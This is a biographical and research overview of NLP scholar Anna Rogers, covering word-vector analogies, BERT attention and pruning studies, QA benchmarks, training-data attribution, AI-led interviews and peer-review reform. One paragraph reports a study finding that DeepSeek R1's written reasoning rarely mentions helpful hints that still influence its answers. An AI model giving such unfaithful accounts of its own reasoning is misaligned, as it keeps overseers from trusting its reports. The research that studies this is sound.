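# Anna Rogers: career, research and public work in natural language processing

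## Career and collaborators, from Tokyo to Copenhagen

Anna Rogers is an associate professor in the Computer Science Department of the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU). She works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. She analyzes what language models learn from text and whether the tests they pass measure what researchers think they measure. She is best known for a 2020 survey of research on the language model BERT, her work to reform peer review in the field, and her public arguments about commercial models, many of them on her blog Hacking Semantics. In *Publications*, Rogers reports 58 publications, more than 8,100 citations and an h-index of 28, meaning that 28 of her papers have at least 28 citations each.

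NLP includes machine translation, search, question answering and chatbots, as well as the study of how such systems work. Most of these systems now use a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict words. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. To predict well, it has to learn a good deal about grammar and the world, so developers can reuse the model for other tasks.

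Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. A system's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. The score is meaningful only if answering correctly requires the ability being tested. But a system may exploit a quirk in the questions, such as that the correct option tends to be the longest, or the same questions may have been in its training data. In much of her work, Rogers tries to find out which of these has happened.

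### Tokyo and word vectors

Rogers earned her PhD in the Department of Language and Information Sciences at the University of Tokyo. Her papers from her years in Japan are about word vectors, also called word embeddings. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a word. An algorithm learns the numbers from the contexts in which the word appears, so words used in similar contexts, such as "coffee" and "tea", have similar lists. Before 2018 most NLP systems took word vectors as their input, and their quality could make a large difference to the result.

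Her main collaborator on the subject was Aleksandr Drozd, later a research scientist at RIKEN, Japan's national research institute. She signed her 2016 papers Anna Gladkova, and the CSAuthors record *Anna Rogers* lists them among her work. One appeared at a student research workshop. Another, *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), questioned the use of word analogies as a benchmark for word vectors, a dispute she carried on for several years. She also presented the problem at a Google seminar in Tokyo in July 2016, according to her list *Selected Talks*.

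Rogers kept working with Drozd after she left Tokyo. They studied word vectors for Japanese in 2018 and were still publishing together in 2022, on BERT. CSAuthors also lists RIKEN among her former affiliations, without dates. She returned there in November 2019 to lecture on BERT.

### UMass Lowell: Rumshisky, Kovaleva and two datasets

In 2017 Rogers joined the Text Machine Lab at the University of Massachusetts Lowell as a postdoctoral researcher with Anna Rumshisky. She gives Tokyo as the place of her doctorate, both on her lab page, *Anna Rogers*, and in a later biography on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society in NLP, though UMass Lowell is sometimes listed by mistake. According to the ACL biography, she and Rumshisky worked on sentiment analysis, temporal annotation, question answering and the analysis of meaning representations.

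Sentiment analysis classifies texts by whether they express a positive, negative or neutral attitude. Systems learn to do this from examples that people have labelled, and such examples were scarce for Russian. Rogers, Romanov and colleagues (2018) released *RuSentiment*, a dataset of 31,185 labelled social media posts, then the largest of its class for Russian. Each post has three annotations. To make the collection more varied, the team selected 6,950 of the posts by a method similar to active learning, in which a model helps choose which examples people label next. They also published annotation guidelines that researchers can use for other languages, and word vectors trained on 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Russian social network VKontakte.

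Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This limits what can be concluded from a system's score on the dataset, because when a system disagrees with the label on a post, the annotators may have disagreed about that post too.

Olga Kovaleva, who also often wrote with Rumshisky, worked with Rogers on both political text and models. In *Calls to Action on Social Media* (2019), Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky tested whether a program could identify posts from Russia's Bolotnaya protests of 2011 to 2013 that urged people to act. The program was fairly accurate, and the volume of such posts had a moderate positive correlation with rally attendance. They saw both benefit and risk in the result, since a censor could use the same detector.

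Temporal annotation was a slower project. Annotators mark which events in a text happened before, after or during others. A text with 50 events has 1,225 pairs, and annotators who judge pairs one at a time cover only a small portion. Rogers and Rumshisky began work on a different scheme, NarrativeTime, at Lowell and published its final form in 2024. Annotators using it place the events on a timeline, which determines the relation between every pair. When the team re-annotated an existing corpus this way, annotators agreed about as well as before and covered many more pairs.

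Meanwhile, in 2018, Google released BERT, a language model built on the Transformer, a neural network design in which each word can draw on every other word in the passage. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Earlier word vectors were the same wherever a word occurred, but BERT produces a new vector for each occurrence, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have different vectors. After this initial training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a chosen task. BERT quickly became the standard baseline in NLP, and Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky began studying what it had learned.

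High scores on reading tests made that question pressing, and the group built a harder test. QuAIL, which Rogers published in 2020 with Kovaleva, Matthew Downey and Rumshisky, contains about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 800 texts: fiction, blogs, political news and users' own stories. Some questions can be answered from the text, some require knowledge of the world, and some have no answer. Rogers's lab page, *Research directions*, describes QuAIL as the first reading dataset to combine the three. When the text lacks the necessary information, a system must judge whether it can still make a confident guess. Labels record the kind of reasoning each question requires, so developers can see which kinds a system fails at as well as how often it fails.

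The best systems of early 2020 scored 30% lower in accuracy on QuAIL than on the most similar existing dataset, which shows that their scores on the earlier dataset overstated their ability. The result applies only to models of that time, and it cannot by itself separate a lack of reasoning from a lack of practice with unanswerable questions.

### The University of Copenhagen

Rogers moved from Lowell to the University of Copenhagen, where she worked with the Copenhagen Center for Social Data Science (SODAS) and the university's machine learning section. One of her projects there, on the use of NLP in social science, ran from 2020 to 2022, according to SODAS's *NLP for social data science*. She began as a postdoc and later became an assistant professor, the title she has in SODAS's *Better Data for NLP*.

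Her closest collaborator in this period was Isabelle Augenstein, who now heads the university's NLP section. Both were interested in how papers and models are evaluated, and they wrote together on the failings of peer review in 2020 and on reading comprehension in 2022. They also set out to organize the many question-answering datasets with Matt Gardner of the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. Rogers and Rumshisky had already counted more than 100 such datasets for a 2020 tutorial, and had warned that systems "solved" most new ones soon after publication, largely by exploiting shallow cues.

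The survey *QA Dataset Explosion* (2022) covers more than 80 datasets from the two preceding years. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein sorted the resources by format and subject and identified gaps. They judged the existing classifications of "reasoning" inadequate and proposed a new one, and they discussed the consequences of the field's heavy focus on English. Such a classification helps developers interpret benchmark scores. Two benchmarks may both be described as tests of reasoning when one requires arithmetic and the other requires guessing a character's motives, and a single average over both hides the difference.

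Social data science also led Rogers to research well beyond benchmarks. She co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Nature Computational Science*, led by Germans Savcisens, that treats a human life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The team used Danish registry data on health, education, work and income, and predicted outcomes such as early death much better than previous methods.

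She also took part in BigScience, a year-long international effort to build a large language model in the open. Hundreds of researchers contributed to the model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and covers 46 natural languages. Through the project, she and Sasha Luccioni helped develop the ROOTS Search Tool, released in 2023, which lets anyone search BLOOM's 1.6 terabytes of training text for an exact phrase or a near match. They later co-wrote a critique of common claims about large language models.

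### The IT University and its grants

Rogers moved from the University of Copenhagen to the IT University of Copenhagen (ITU), first as an assistant professor. Biographies differ on when she became an associate professor. ITU's *Grant ITU researcher working for transparency in training data for AI*, dated 24 January 2024, describes her as an assistant professor. *Anna Rogers joins the ARR as a new Editor-in-Chief!*, published on 19 March 2024 by ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system for the ACL's conferences, describes her as an associate professor. If both notices were up to date, she was promoted between those dates.

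Two grants pay for much of her laboratory. The first is a 2023 grant from Independent Research Fund Denmark's Inge Lehmann programme, which supports research talent and aims for a more equal balance between men and women in Danish research. In that round, 27 of 178 applicants succeeded, according to Aarhus University's *Five AU researchers receive a total of DKK 15.5 million*. Rogers is using the money, in a planned collaboration with New York University, to develop a benchmark that rewards systems for generalizing rather than memorizing their training data. The benchmark caps the amount of training text to make it feasible to check what a model was trained on and to give researchers a reason to look for more efficient methods instead of larger models.

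*DECAF* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Rogers, 2025) describes a tool from her group that serves the same purpose. It filters a text collection by linguistic features, so that experimenters can control exactly how the training text differs from the test text. The researchers applied it to a corpus of 115 million words, far smaller than those used to train commercial models, and indexed 1.1 billion annotations.

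The second grant, a Villum Young Investigator award of about 940,000 euros, came in January 2024 from the Villum Foundation, a Danish funder of science. It supports PlagAIrism, a project on tracing a generative model's output back to its training data. Rogers hopes that such methods could change how the writers of that data receive credit and payment. This goal is more ambitious than that of the ROOTS Search Tool, because a search can show that a similar passage exists in the training data but not that the passage caused the model's output.

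*Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) suggests that a model's own account of its reasoning is a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles, some with added hints. The model's written reasoning mentioned strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. Helpful hints still affected the model, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one.

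### Interviews by machine: the project with Carlsen

Rogers returned to social science with her third Danish grant, a Villum Synergy grant that she and Hjalmar Bang Carlsen, a sociological methods specialist at SODAS, won in October 2024, as reported in the IT University of Copenhagen's *ITU researcher awarded Villum Synergy grant for qualitative data project*. The grant is worth just under 4 million kroner and runs until the end of October 2027. Carlsen leads the project, AInterviewer, which starts from an old trade-off between surveys and long interviews. Surveys reach thousands of people but confine them to prepared questions, while long interviews let people explain themselves but take so much labour that researchers can hold only a few dozen.

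Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026), in *AInterviewer*, a demonstration paper at that year's ACL conference with Rogers and Carlsen among its authors, present the resulting software. A researcher first writes an interview guide with main questions and examples of follow-ups. Three kinds of "agent", each a language model with its own instructions, then share the work:

- A classification agent answers yes-or-no questions at fixed points. Has the respondent already covered the next question? Have they refused to answer? Have there been enough follow-ups?
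- A reformulation agent rewords a main question when the respondent has already touched on it.
- A probing agent writes follow-up questions in response to what the person has just said.

So the guide, not the model, determines the course of the interview. Researchers can have the software ask everyone the main questions in exactly the same words, which makes the answers comparable. The software can also use openly available models running on a university's own machines, so confidential answers don't have to be sent to a company and other researchers can repeat the study with the same model.

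A pilot study randomly assigned 40 university students to a trained human interviewer or to AInterviewer. The human interviewers received answers 38% longer per question, though the difference was not statistically significant. The AI-led interviews still produced more text overall because the software composed its questions faster and so asked more of them. Answers in the two groups were equally relevant (4.9 on a five-point scale). Answers to humans were slightly more specific (3.8 against 3.5), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

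Gårdhus and colleagues call the results promising but preliminary, and do not think the system can replace expert interviewers. Their caution is right, because a pilot with 40 people could easily have missed a real difference in quality, and the researchers who ran it also scored the answers. The system's advantage in volume comes from composing questions quickly in a chat, and might shrink against a human who conducts the interview aloud. But the pilot used a small model derived from one released in 2023. The team has since begun testing the much larger gpt-oss-120b, and reports better follow-up questions and handling of languages other than English.

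Safety is a harder limit to overcome. The software cannot yet flag a respondent who mentions self-harm, so its developers restrict it to highly controlled settings.

Carlsen and his colleagues plan a larger comparison, using 850 AI-led interviews, 50 ordinary interviews and 400 survey responses to study Danish views on the green transition (University of Copenhagen, *New project will develop the use of artificial intelligence for interviews*, 2024). Carlsen expects AI-led interviews to complement surveys and ordinary interviews as a third way of collecting data.

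## Studies of what word vectors and BERT encode

Before her projects on training data and interviews, Rogers worked mainly on what models learn about language and how researchers can find out. Between 2016 and 2022, she and her collaborators studied word vectors and then BERT. The scores below describe the systems of that time, which are long out of date.

### Word analogies and the vector offset

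In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that simple arithmetic on word vectors could answer some analogy questions. To complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts the vector for "man" and adds the vector for "woman". It then looks for the word x whose vector is closest to the result:

answer = the x with the highest cos(x, king − man + woman)

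Here cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The answer is often "queen". Researchers call the difference woman − man an offset, and the method assumes that every pair of words in the same relation has the same offset. Analogy questions became a standard benchmark for word vectors, usually the Google analogy test, which has 19,544 questions.

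Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, argued that the benchmark does not measure what its users think it does. Results depend heavily on an easily overlooked rule that the program may not answer with any of the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the method without this rule. The closest word was then the third word of the question (here "king") in 93% of cases and the second ("woman") in another 5%, so it was the right answer in at most 2%. Rogers and her co-authors found the same tendency on a larger test.

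This happens because the offset is usually short. Adding woman − man to "king" moves the point only a little, so "king" is still the closest word. Once the rule removes "king", the program returns the next closest word, which was probably already near "king" before the arithmetic.

Plurals are a clear example. "Banana" and "bananas" appear in nearly the same contexts, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves an offset of almost nothing. Adding this offset to "apple" gives roughly "apple" again. The rule excludes "apple" as an answer, and the nearest remaining word may well be "apples", so the program can be right even though the offset contributed very little. When Linzen ignored the first two words and took the nearest neighbour of the third, he got 70% of the plural questions right. When he subtracted the offset instead of adding it, he still got 45%.

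To see how general the problem was, Rogers, Drozd and Li used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which she and Drozd had built with Satoshi Matsuoka. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, making 98,000 questions. They tested two widely used sets of English vectors, GloVe and Word2Vec, and grouped the questions by how similar the words' vectors were. Accuracy generally fell as the answer's vector got further from those of the words in the question. Average accuracy was 59% for grammatical forms such as follow/follows, 26% for facts about the world, and 8% for word formation such as happy/happiness, where the new word is a different part of speech and appears in different contexts.

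Irregular offsets were a problem as well as distance. The team tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using the offsets from ten other pairs of verbs with and without "re-". Only apply/reapply gave the right answer. Tell/retell gave "betrothed", engage/reengage gave "eloped" and appear/reappear gave "marries". The distance between "marry" and "remarry" is the same in all ten questions, so the different answers must come from the offsets.

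The exclusion rule can also lower a model's score. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to ...", the right answer is "white", which the rule excludes.

Rogers and colleagues concluded that an analogy score mostly shows whether the relation chosen by the test's designers happens to connect near neighbours. No set of vectors could do well on every relation, since a word's plural, synonyms and opposite cannot all be its nearest neighbour. A low score also does not prove that the vectors lack the information, since the offset method may fail to retrieve it. In their 2016 paper questioning the benchmark, Drozd and colleagues trained a classifier on many pairs to learn what the answers had in common, such as being capital cities, and then chose a likely member of that class close to the question word. On word formation, this raised the accuracy of one set of vectors from 11.2% with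 the offset method to 45.6%.

Distance and type of relation go together in the 2017 study, so it cannot fully separate the effect of distance from whatever else makes word formation difficult. Research in psychology supports its general point, however. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared offsets with human judgments and found that offsets captured some relations better than others. They also found evidence of deeper limits that follow from the geometry of vector spaces.

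### Attention heads in BERT

The analogy test did not suit BERT, whose word vectors change with context, so Rogers and her colleagues in Lowell examined the model's parts instead. The smaller version of BERT has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For each word, a head computes weights that determine how much every word in the passage contributes to that word's next vector. For a passage of L words, these weights form an L × L grid, which researchers can view as an image. If a head consistently linked verbs to their subjects, for example, the links would be visible in its images.

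Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, labelled about 400 of these images by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. They found five patterns:

- Vertical: most words give their weight to the same few positions, mainly the markers that BERT's input format places at the start of the text and at the end of each sentence.
- Diagonal: each word gives its weight to the word before or after it.
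- Vertical and diagonal: a mixture of these two.
- Block: words spread their weight over their own sentence, in tasks that involve two sentences.
- Heterogeneous: everything else, with no fixed shape.

The team thought the heterogeneous pattern was the most likely to reflect grammar or meaning. It made up 32% to 61% of the images, depending on the task. These figures are upper limits on the share of images that reflect grammar or meaning, because an irregular pattern may reflect neither. A separate analysis, *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), also found that heads often gave more than half their attention to the special markers and to punctuation.

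Two of the 144 heads did seem to track meaning. In 473 sentences annotated for who does what to whom, they gave unusually high weight to the annotated links, such as the one between "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". But when the researchers switched off either head, accuracy did not fall on any task, so the model had apparently learned the relation without relying on it for those tasks.

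The researchers switched off a head by setting all its attention weights to 1/L, where L is the length of the input, so that every word counted equally. The head still passed information on, but without its learned pattern. They tested this on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language tasks. On every task, switching off certain heads raised the score, and the best gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Switching off all 12 heads in the first layer raised the score by 3.2 points on RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On two much larger datasets, switching off a layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

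Some of these gains are probably luck, since the best of 144 results will look good by chance and RTE is a small dataset. But on RTE and on a paraphrase task, switching off a random head raised the score on average, which is harder to explain by chance. The safest conclusion is that many heads were redundant. BERT may still have encoded some grammar. English subjects usually stand next to their verbs, so a head with a diagonal attention pattern might track grammar without the image showing it.

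BERT clearly learned something from pre-training. On MNLI, a larger test of whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 78.6% when fine-tuned from its pre-trained weights and 61.0% when fine-tuned from random weights. It was still unclear where the network stored this knowledge.

### Pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

If many heads are redundant, removing them might leave a small core that researchers could interpret. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested this idea in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, using the lottery ticket hypothesis that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had proposed for neural networks in general. The hypothesis holds that a large, randomly initialized network contains smaller subnetworks, called "winning tickets", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone for about as long. BERT's starting weights,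 however, come from pre-training, and only the small final layer added for each task is random.

The team compared two kinds of pruning. One, magnitude pruning, removes individual weights. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on a task and deleted the 10% of weights closest to zero, anywhere in the model. They repeated this as long as the score stayed above 90% of the full model's.

Structured pruning removes whole components: attention heads and the feed-forward block in each layer, which processes the heads' output. To rank the components, the team gave each one a switch, ξ, and measured how sensitive the model's error was to it:

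importance = average of |∂(error) / ∂ξ|

A component is important if adjusting its switch slightly would raise or lower the error a lot. In each round, the researchers removed the least important 10% of heads and the least important feed-forward block, with the same 90% limit.

The parts that survived were the "good" subnetwork. For comparison, the team built a random subnetwork of the same size and a "bad" one from the discarded parts, adding some of the surviving parts where needed to match the size. They reset each to BERT's pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again, using five random seeds. These are the average scores, in % correct, on three of the nine tasks:

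| Network | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | SST-2 (is a text positive or negative?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Magnitude pruning: good | 84 | 91 | 92 |
| Magnitude pruning: random | 76 | 81 | 83 |
| Magnitude pruning: bad | 62 | 61 | 82 |
| Structured pruning: good | 80 | 89 | 87 |
| Structured pruning: random | 79 | 84 | 89 |
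| Structured pruning: bad | 80 | 77 | 86 |

The hypothesis held with magnitude pruning, because the good subnetworks nearly matched the full model and the others did worse. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), a concurrent study, also found subnetworks that matched the full model, with 40% to 90% of the weights removed depending on the task.

With structured pruning, random subnetworks did about as well as good ones on most tasks. Even the bad subnetworks averaged 67 across the nine tasks, about the same as an older kind of system built on word vectors, while a BERT of the same size with random starting weights averaged 52. So the parts that seemed least useful retained much of the benefit of pre-training.

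The word "bad" exaggerates the contrast, though. Most good subnetworks took up more than half of the model, so a bad one of equal size had to include some good parts. The team also chose and tested the subnetworks on the same data. This suited their aim of finding the best and worst parts for a given dataset, but the scores do not measure how the subnetworks would do on new text.

The experiments did not find the hoped-for core of a few heads that hold the necessary knowledge of language. Such heads should survive whatever the random seed, but agreement between seeds on which heads survived was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15 to 0.32. The heads that survived every time were no more likely than others to have the heterogeneous pattern (a correlation of about 0.02). Similar tasks did not reliably share heads either. Two paraphrase tasks had less in common with each other than one of them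 had with MNLI.

Rogers explained the work in plain language in *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, published in The Gradient. She wrote that the results were good news for anyone who wanted a smaller BERT but bad news for interpretability. She left open whether most components were redundant or differed in ways that the importance scores were too crude to detect. Prasanna and colleagues also asked whether BERT's success came from knowledge of language. The GLUE tasks might be easy, and pre-training might help mainly by giving the weights a starting point from which fine-tuning works well.

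### The survey of BERT research

Many other groups were studying BERT at the same time. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed results that often seemed to contradict one another. Its first version, in February 2020, covered about 40 papers, and the final version later that year covered about 150.

There was fairly strong evidence that BERT's vectors contained information about parts of speech and sentence structure, and that the information about structure was most prominent in the middle layers. BERT could also match verbs to their subjects, even in meaningless sentences. Yet it handled negation badly, and in one study its predictions did not change when the experimenters shuffled the words. The survey suggests that BERT either had incomplete knowledge of grammar or did not need it for its tasks. It favours the second explanation because extra training in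 grammatical analysis had made little difference to performance.

BERT's knowledge of meaning was also patchy. It sensibly rated "to tip a chef" as more likely than "to tip a robin" but less likely than "to tip a waiter". But it represented numbers poorly, and when researchers replaced the names in a test of who a pronoun refers to, 85% of its predictions changed. It could fill in many facts about the world but could not combine them. For example, it could supply the facts that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people.

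Much of this evidence came from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's vectors to predict properties such as each word's part of speech. If a probe succeeds, the information is in the vectors, but the model may never use it, as with the two heads that tracked meaning. A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. Different probes sometimes gave opposite results. Rogers and colleagues therefore recommended methods that test what a model uses, such as removing one kind of information and measuring how much worse the model performs. An early study using this method found that BERT relied on part-of-speech information to predict words.

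The survey also documented how much of BERT was unnecessary. One compressed version, TinyBERT, was 7.5 times smaller and kept 96% of BERT's performance. Nobody could say why training on so much text had left so many redundant parts, or exactly what pre-training contributed. Another group had found that heads with grammatical functions were among the last to be pruned from a translation model, but Rogers's team had found the opposite in BERT. The two groups used different models and methods, so the survey treats the question as unresolved.

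### Shortcuts and a definition of competent reading

One explanation for how models score well without using much grammar is that they exploit quirks in the test data, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose a passage describes the philosopher Leo Strauss, adds that "he was born in Germany", and mentions one of his books, and the question is where the book's author was born. A careful reader works out who wrote the book and whom "he" refers to. A program could get the same correct answer by recognizing that a "where" question needs a place and picking the one nearest to the word "born". "A Primer in BERTology" states that there is no reason to expect BERT to ignore a shortcut if the data contains one.

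This makes it hard to say when a system understands a text. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, considered the word "understanding" misleading for the systems of the time and defined something easier to test. A system has human-level competence at a task if and only if:

1. it performs the task correctly;
2. it does so by relying mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant;
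3. it continues to do so when the data changes in ways that would not trouble such a speaker.

The second condition does not require machines to think like people. If a system predicted patients' health from a drug interaction that nobody knew about, experts could accept this as a discovery, but they would not accept a prediction based on the release dates of Marvel films.

The researchers applied the definition to how five BERT-family models compare things and work out whom a pronoun refers to. They made small edits to the questions or passages in ways that should change the answer, such as replacing "earlier" with "later" in "Which film came out earlier?" In 100 of the pronoun passages, they added a sentence that made someone else the right answer. A model that follows the expected reasoning should get both versions right.

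Most models still did well on comparisons after the team changed the questions. On a measure of overlap with the correct answer, the strongest model, RoBERTa-large, fell from 99.4 to 98.9, and the standard BERT fell from 98.4 to 91.8. The drops were larger on pronouns, from 92.0 to 70.7 for RoBERTa-large and from 82.5 to 39.2 for BERT. When the team changed the comparison questions again, using words that had not appeared in the training questions, RoBERTa-large dropped to 77.2 and BERT to 58.1. The models had learned to handle particular words such as "earlier" rather than comparison in general, so they failed the third condition.

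The second condition was harder to check. The team used two methods to estimate how much each word in the input affected the answer. By one method, larger models appeared to rely more on the right words, and by the other, less. The team also could not identify the shortcut for pronouns. Their best simple rule, which chose the sentence most like the question and took a name or place of the right type from it, scored 21.5, while even the smallest BERT scored 51. The third condition is therefore the most useful part of the definition in practice, because researchers can test it without knowing how a model works inside.

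### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has partly revised the 2017 account of analogies. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a theory of why the offset method works at all. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects which words appear nearby independently of the others. Methods such as GloVe build vectors that approximate

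log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

This compares how often words i and j appear together with how often they would by chance. Under the theory, the fraction inside the brackets is a product with one factor for each attribute. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so changing one attribute moves every word's vector by the same amount, and king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

The pattern survived when the researchers added noise, and even when they removed the data on the word pairs that made up an analogy. The theory also agreed well with statistics from Wikipedia. So the regularity is real and not only a side effect of which words are neighbours. But the exact result depends on attributes acting independently, and the researchers tested the theory on the Google questions, which cover the easier relations. The offset method still has trouble with the irregular "re-" verbs.

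*ICA Lens* (2026) separates the fixed input vectors of Qwen 3.5 2B, a small current language model, into components that researchers can label. "King" and "queen" share a "royal" component, and "queen" also has a strong "female" one. But the words differ in other components too, including those for the letters K and Q. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's therefore gives more than a difference in gender, as Rogers, Drozd and Li had warned.

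Later research has also supported the doubts about probes raised in the survey. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the results of probing a model for syntax do not explain how well it does on tests of specific grammatical rules.

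## Reforming peer review in NLP

Rogers's doubts about benchmark scores also bear on which papers the field should publish. NLP researchers publish mainly at conferences, where volunteers review anonymous submissions and the main program has room for a fifth to a quarter of them. On 3 April 2020 Rogers published a blog post, "Peer review in NLP: Reject-if-not-SOTA", about reviewers who reject a paper because its system does not beat the state of the art (SOTA), the best published score on a benchmark. Within four years she had helped run reviewing for the field's main conference and become an editor of the reviewing system that the field's major conferences share.

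### Why a top score is neither necessary nor sufficient

Rogers argues that a state-of-the-art (SOTA) result is neither necessary nor sufficient for a research contribution, and she and Isabelle Augenstein repeated the point in The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*. It is not necessary because systems can improve in other ways. Suppose a new system scores half a point below the best one but needs a tenth of the computing power. Many users would prefer it, and other researchers could learn from how it reduces computation. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, also mention systems that learn from less data or are easier to interpret. Some valuable papers, such as those that present a theory or a new dataset, may have no score to compare.

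A top score is not enough to show that a method is better. The winning system may have had more training data, its developers may have compared it unfairly with older systems, or the benchmark may be flawed. Rogers and Augenstein add that the demand for top scores encourages researchers to compete by using ever more data and computing power. New models also appear so fast that experiments are often out of date by the time researchers submit them.

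A score has the advantage that any reviewer can check it, whatever their specialty. Rogers and Augenstein also agree that an engineering paper should show a significant improvement over earlier methods, but they argue that the improvement doesn't have to be in accuracy.

The argument soon drew attention. By the end of May 2020, the organizers of EMNLP, another of the ACL's main conferences, had issued *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020). They told reviewers not to accept a paper just because its results were better, or reject one just because they weren't, and suggested asking "state of which art?" *Reviewing in NLP*, a tutorial by Cohen, Fort and colleagues, refers students to Rogers's post for a discussion of real reviews.

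However, criticizing reviewers may not change much. A reviewer who does not know a paper's subject cannot easily judge its idea, so authors have good reason to offer something easier to judge, such as a top benchmark score. If so, much of the fault lies in how conferences assign papers to reviewers.

### A badly defined task

Later in 2020, Rogers and Augenstein similarly argued that bad reviews result mostly from what conferences ask reviewers to do.

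Conferences unrealistically expect reviewers to catch errors and recognize important work. A reviewer with a few hours to spare cannot repeat an experiment. Importance is also hard to foresee. The paper on ELMo, a well-known forerunner of BERT, received low scores at one conference and won an award at the next.

In practice, reviewers have to help rank all the submissions so that the chairs can accept the top quarter. Rogers and Augenstein think this is impossible, because most papers near the cutoff are almost equally good. They draw on a hypothesis that the merit of papers follows Zipf's law. In its simplest form, the merit of the paper ranked k is proportional to 1/k. If a conference accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, the last accepted paper is then better than the first rejected one by

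(1/250) / (1/251) − 1 = 0.4%

The hypothesis rests on citation counts, which Rogers and Augenstein consider a poor measure of merit because they also depend on fame and publicity. Better evidence comes from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which in 2014 had two committees independently review the same tenth of its submissions. The committees disagreed on 57% of the accepted papers, so a second committee would have rejected more than half of them.

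A reviewer may also have to choose between different kinds of papers, such as a careful evaluation of an old model and a weaker evaluation of an original one, or an experiment and a theoretical argument. There is no correct choice unless the conference has decided what it values more.

Reviewers therefore fall back on shortcuts, and they have no incentive not to, because reviewing is unpaid and brings little recognition. They require a top benchmark score, or mark a paper down because it has language errors, uses a simple method, or studies a language other than English. Penalizing the choice of language is especially hard to defend, since a method tested only on Estonian is no less general than one tested only on English.

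Rogers and Augenstein suspect that reviewers also replace the hard question "How good is this paper?" with an easier one, such as "Is there an obvious way to improve it?" This would explain why short papers, which leave more out, are accepted less often. In 2020, EMNLP accepted 24.6% of long papers and 16.7% of short ones.

They proposed several changes:

- match reviewers to papers by method as well as topic;
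- give different kinds of paper their own review forms and quotas;
- announce before the deadline what the conference values most;
- stop asking for an overall score, and ask about specific qualities such as soundness and originality.

They opposed making reviews public. Public reviews might make reviewers more careful, but could also reduce the number of volunteers and expose junior researchers to reprisals for negative reviews.

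They also had doubts about *Findings*, a companion volume that EMNLP introduced in 2020 for solid papers that had narrowly missed the main program. It let the conference accept another 15.5% of submissions, including their own paper. But they expected hiring committees to treat it as second-tier, and reviewers to push unfashionable work into it.

The paper's reviewers complained that it proposed nothing new. Rogers and Augenstein replied that this was the problem, because everyone knew the remedies but nobody had the job of testing them. New organizers take over each conference every year and change several things at once. In 2020, for example, ACL made all authors register as reviewers while EMNLP had senior reviewers mentor junior ones, and nobody could tell which policy had worked better.

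### The test at ACL 2023

Rogers had a chance to test these ideas when she, Jordan Boyd-Graber and Naoaki Okazaki were program chairs of ACL 2023, which received a record 4,864 submissions. The chairs published their results with Marzena Karpinska, who helped analyze the data, in *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023).

They began with how papers reach reviewers. Conferences usually rely on software that scores the similarity between a submission's abstract and each reviewer's publications. In a 2022 survey by Terne Thorn Jakobsen and Rogers, authors, reviewers and chairs all generally considered these scores the least important factor in a good match. Among reviewers, 54% had received papers in the right area whose subject did not interest them, and 45% had received papers whose research question did not interest them. More than 27% of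 authors had received reviews from someone uninterested in their subject.

The records behind the scores are also often wrong. Only about 75% of ACL 2023's reviewers confirmed that their profile on Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, was accurate. The profile Semantic Scholar had created for "Anna Rogers" mixed the work of at least three people.

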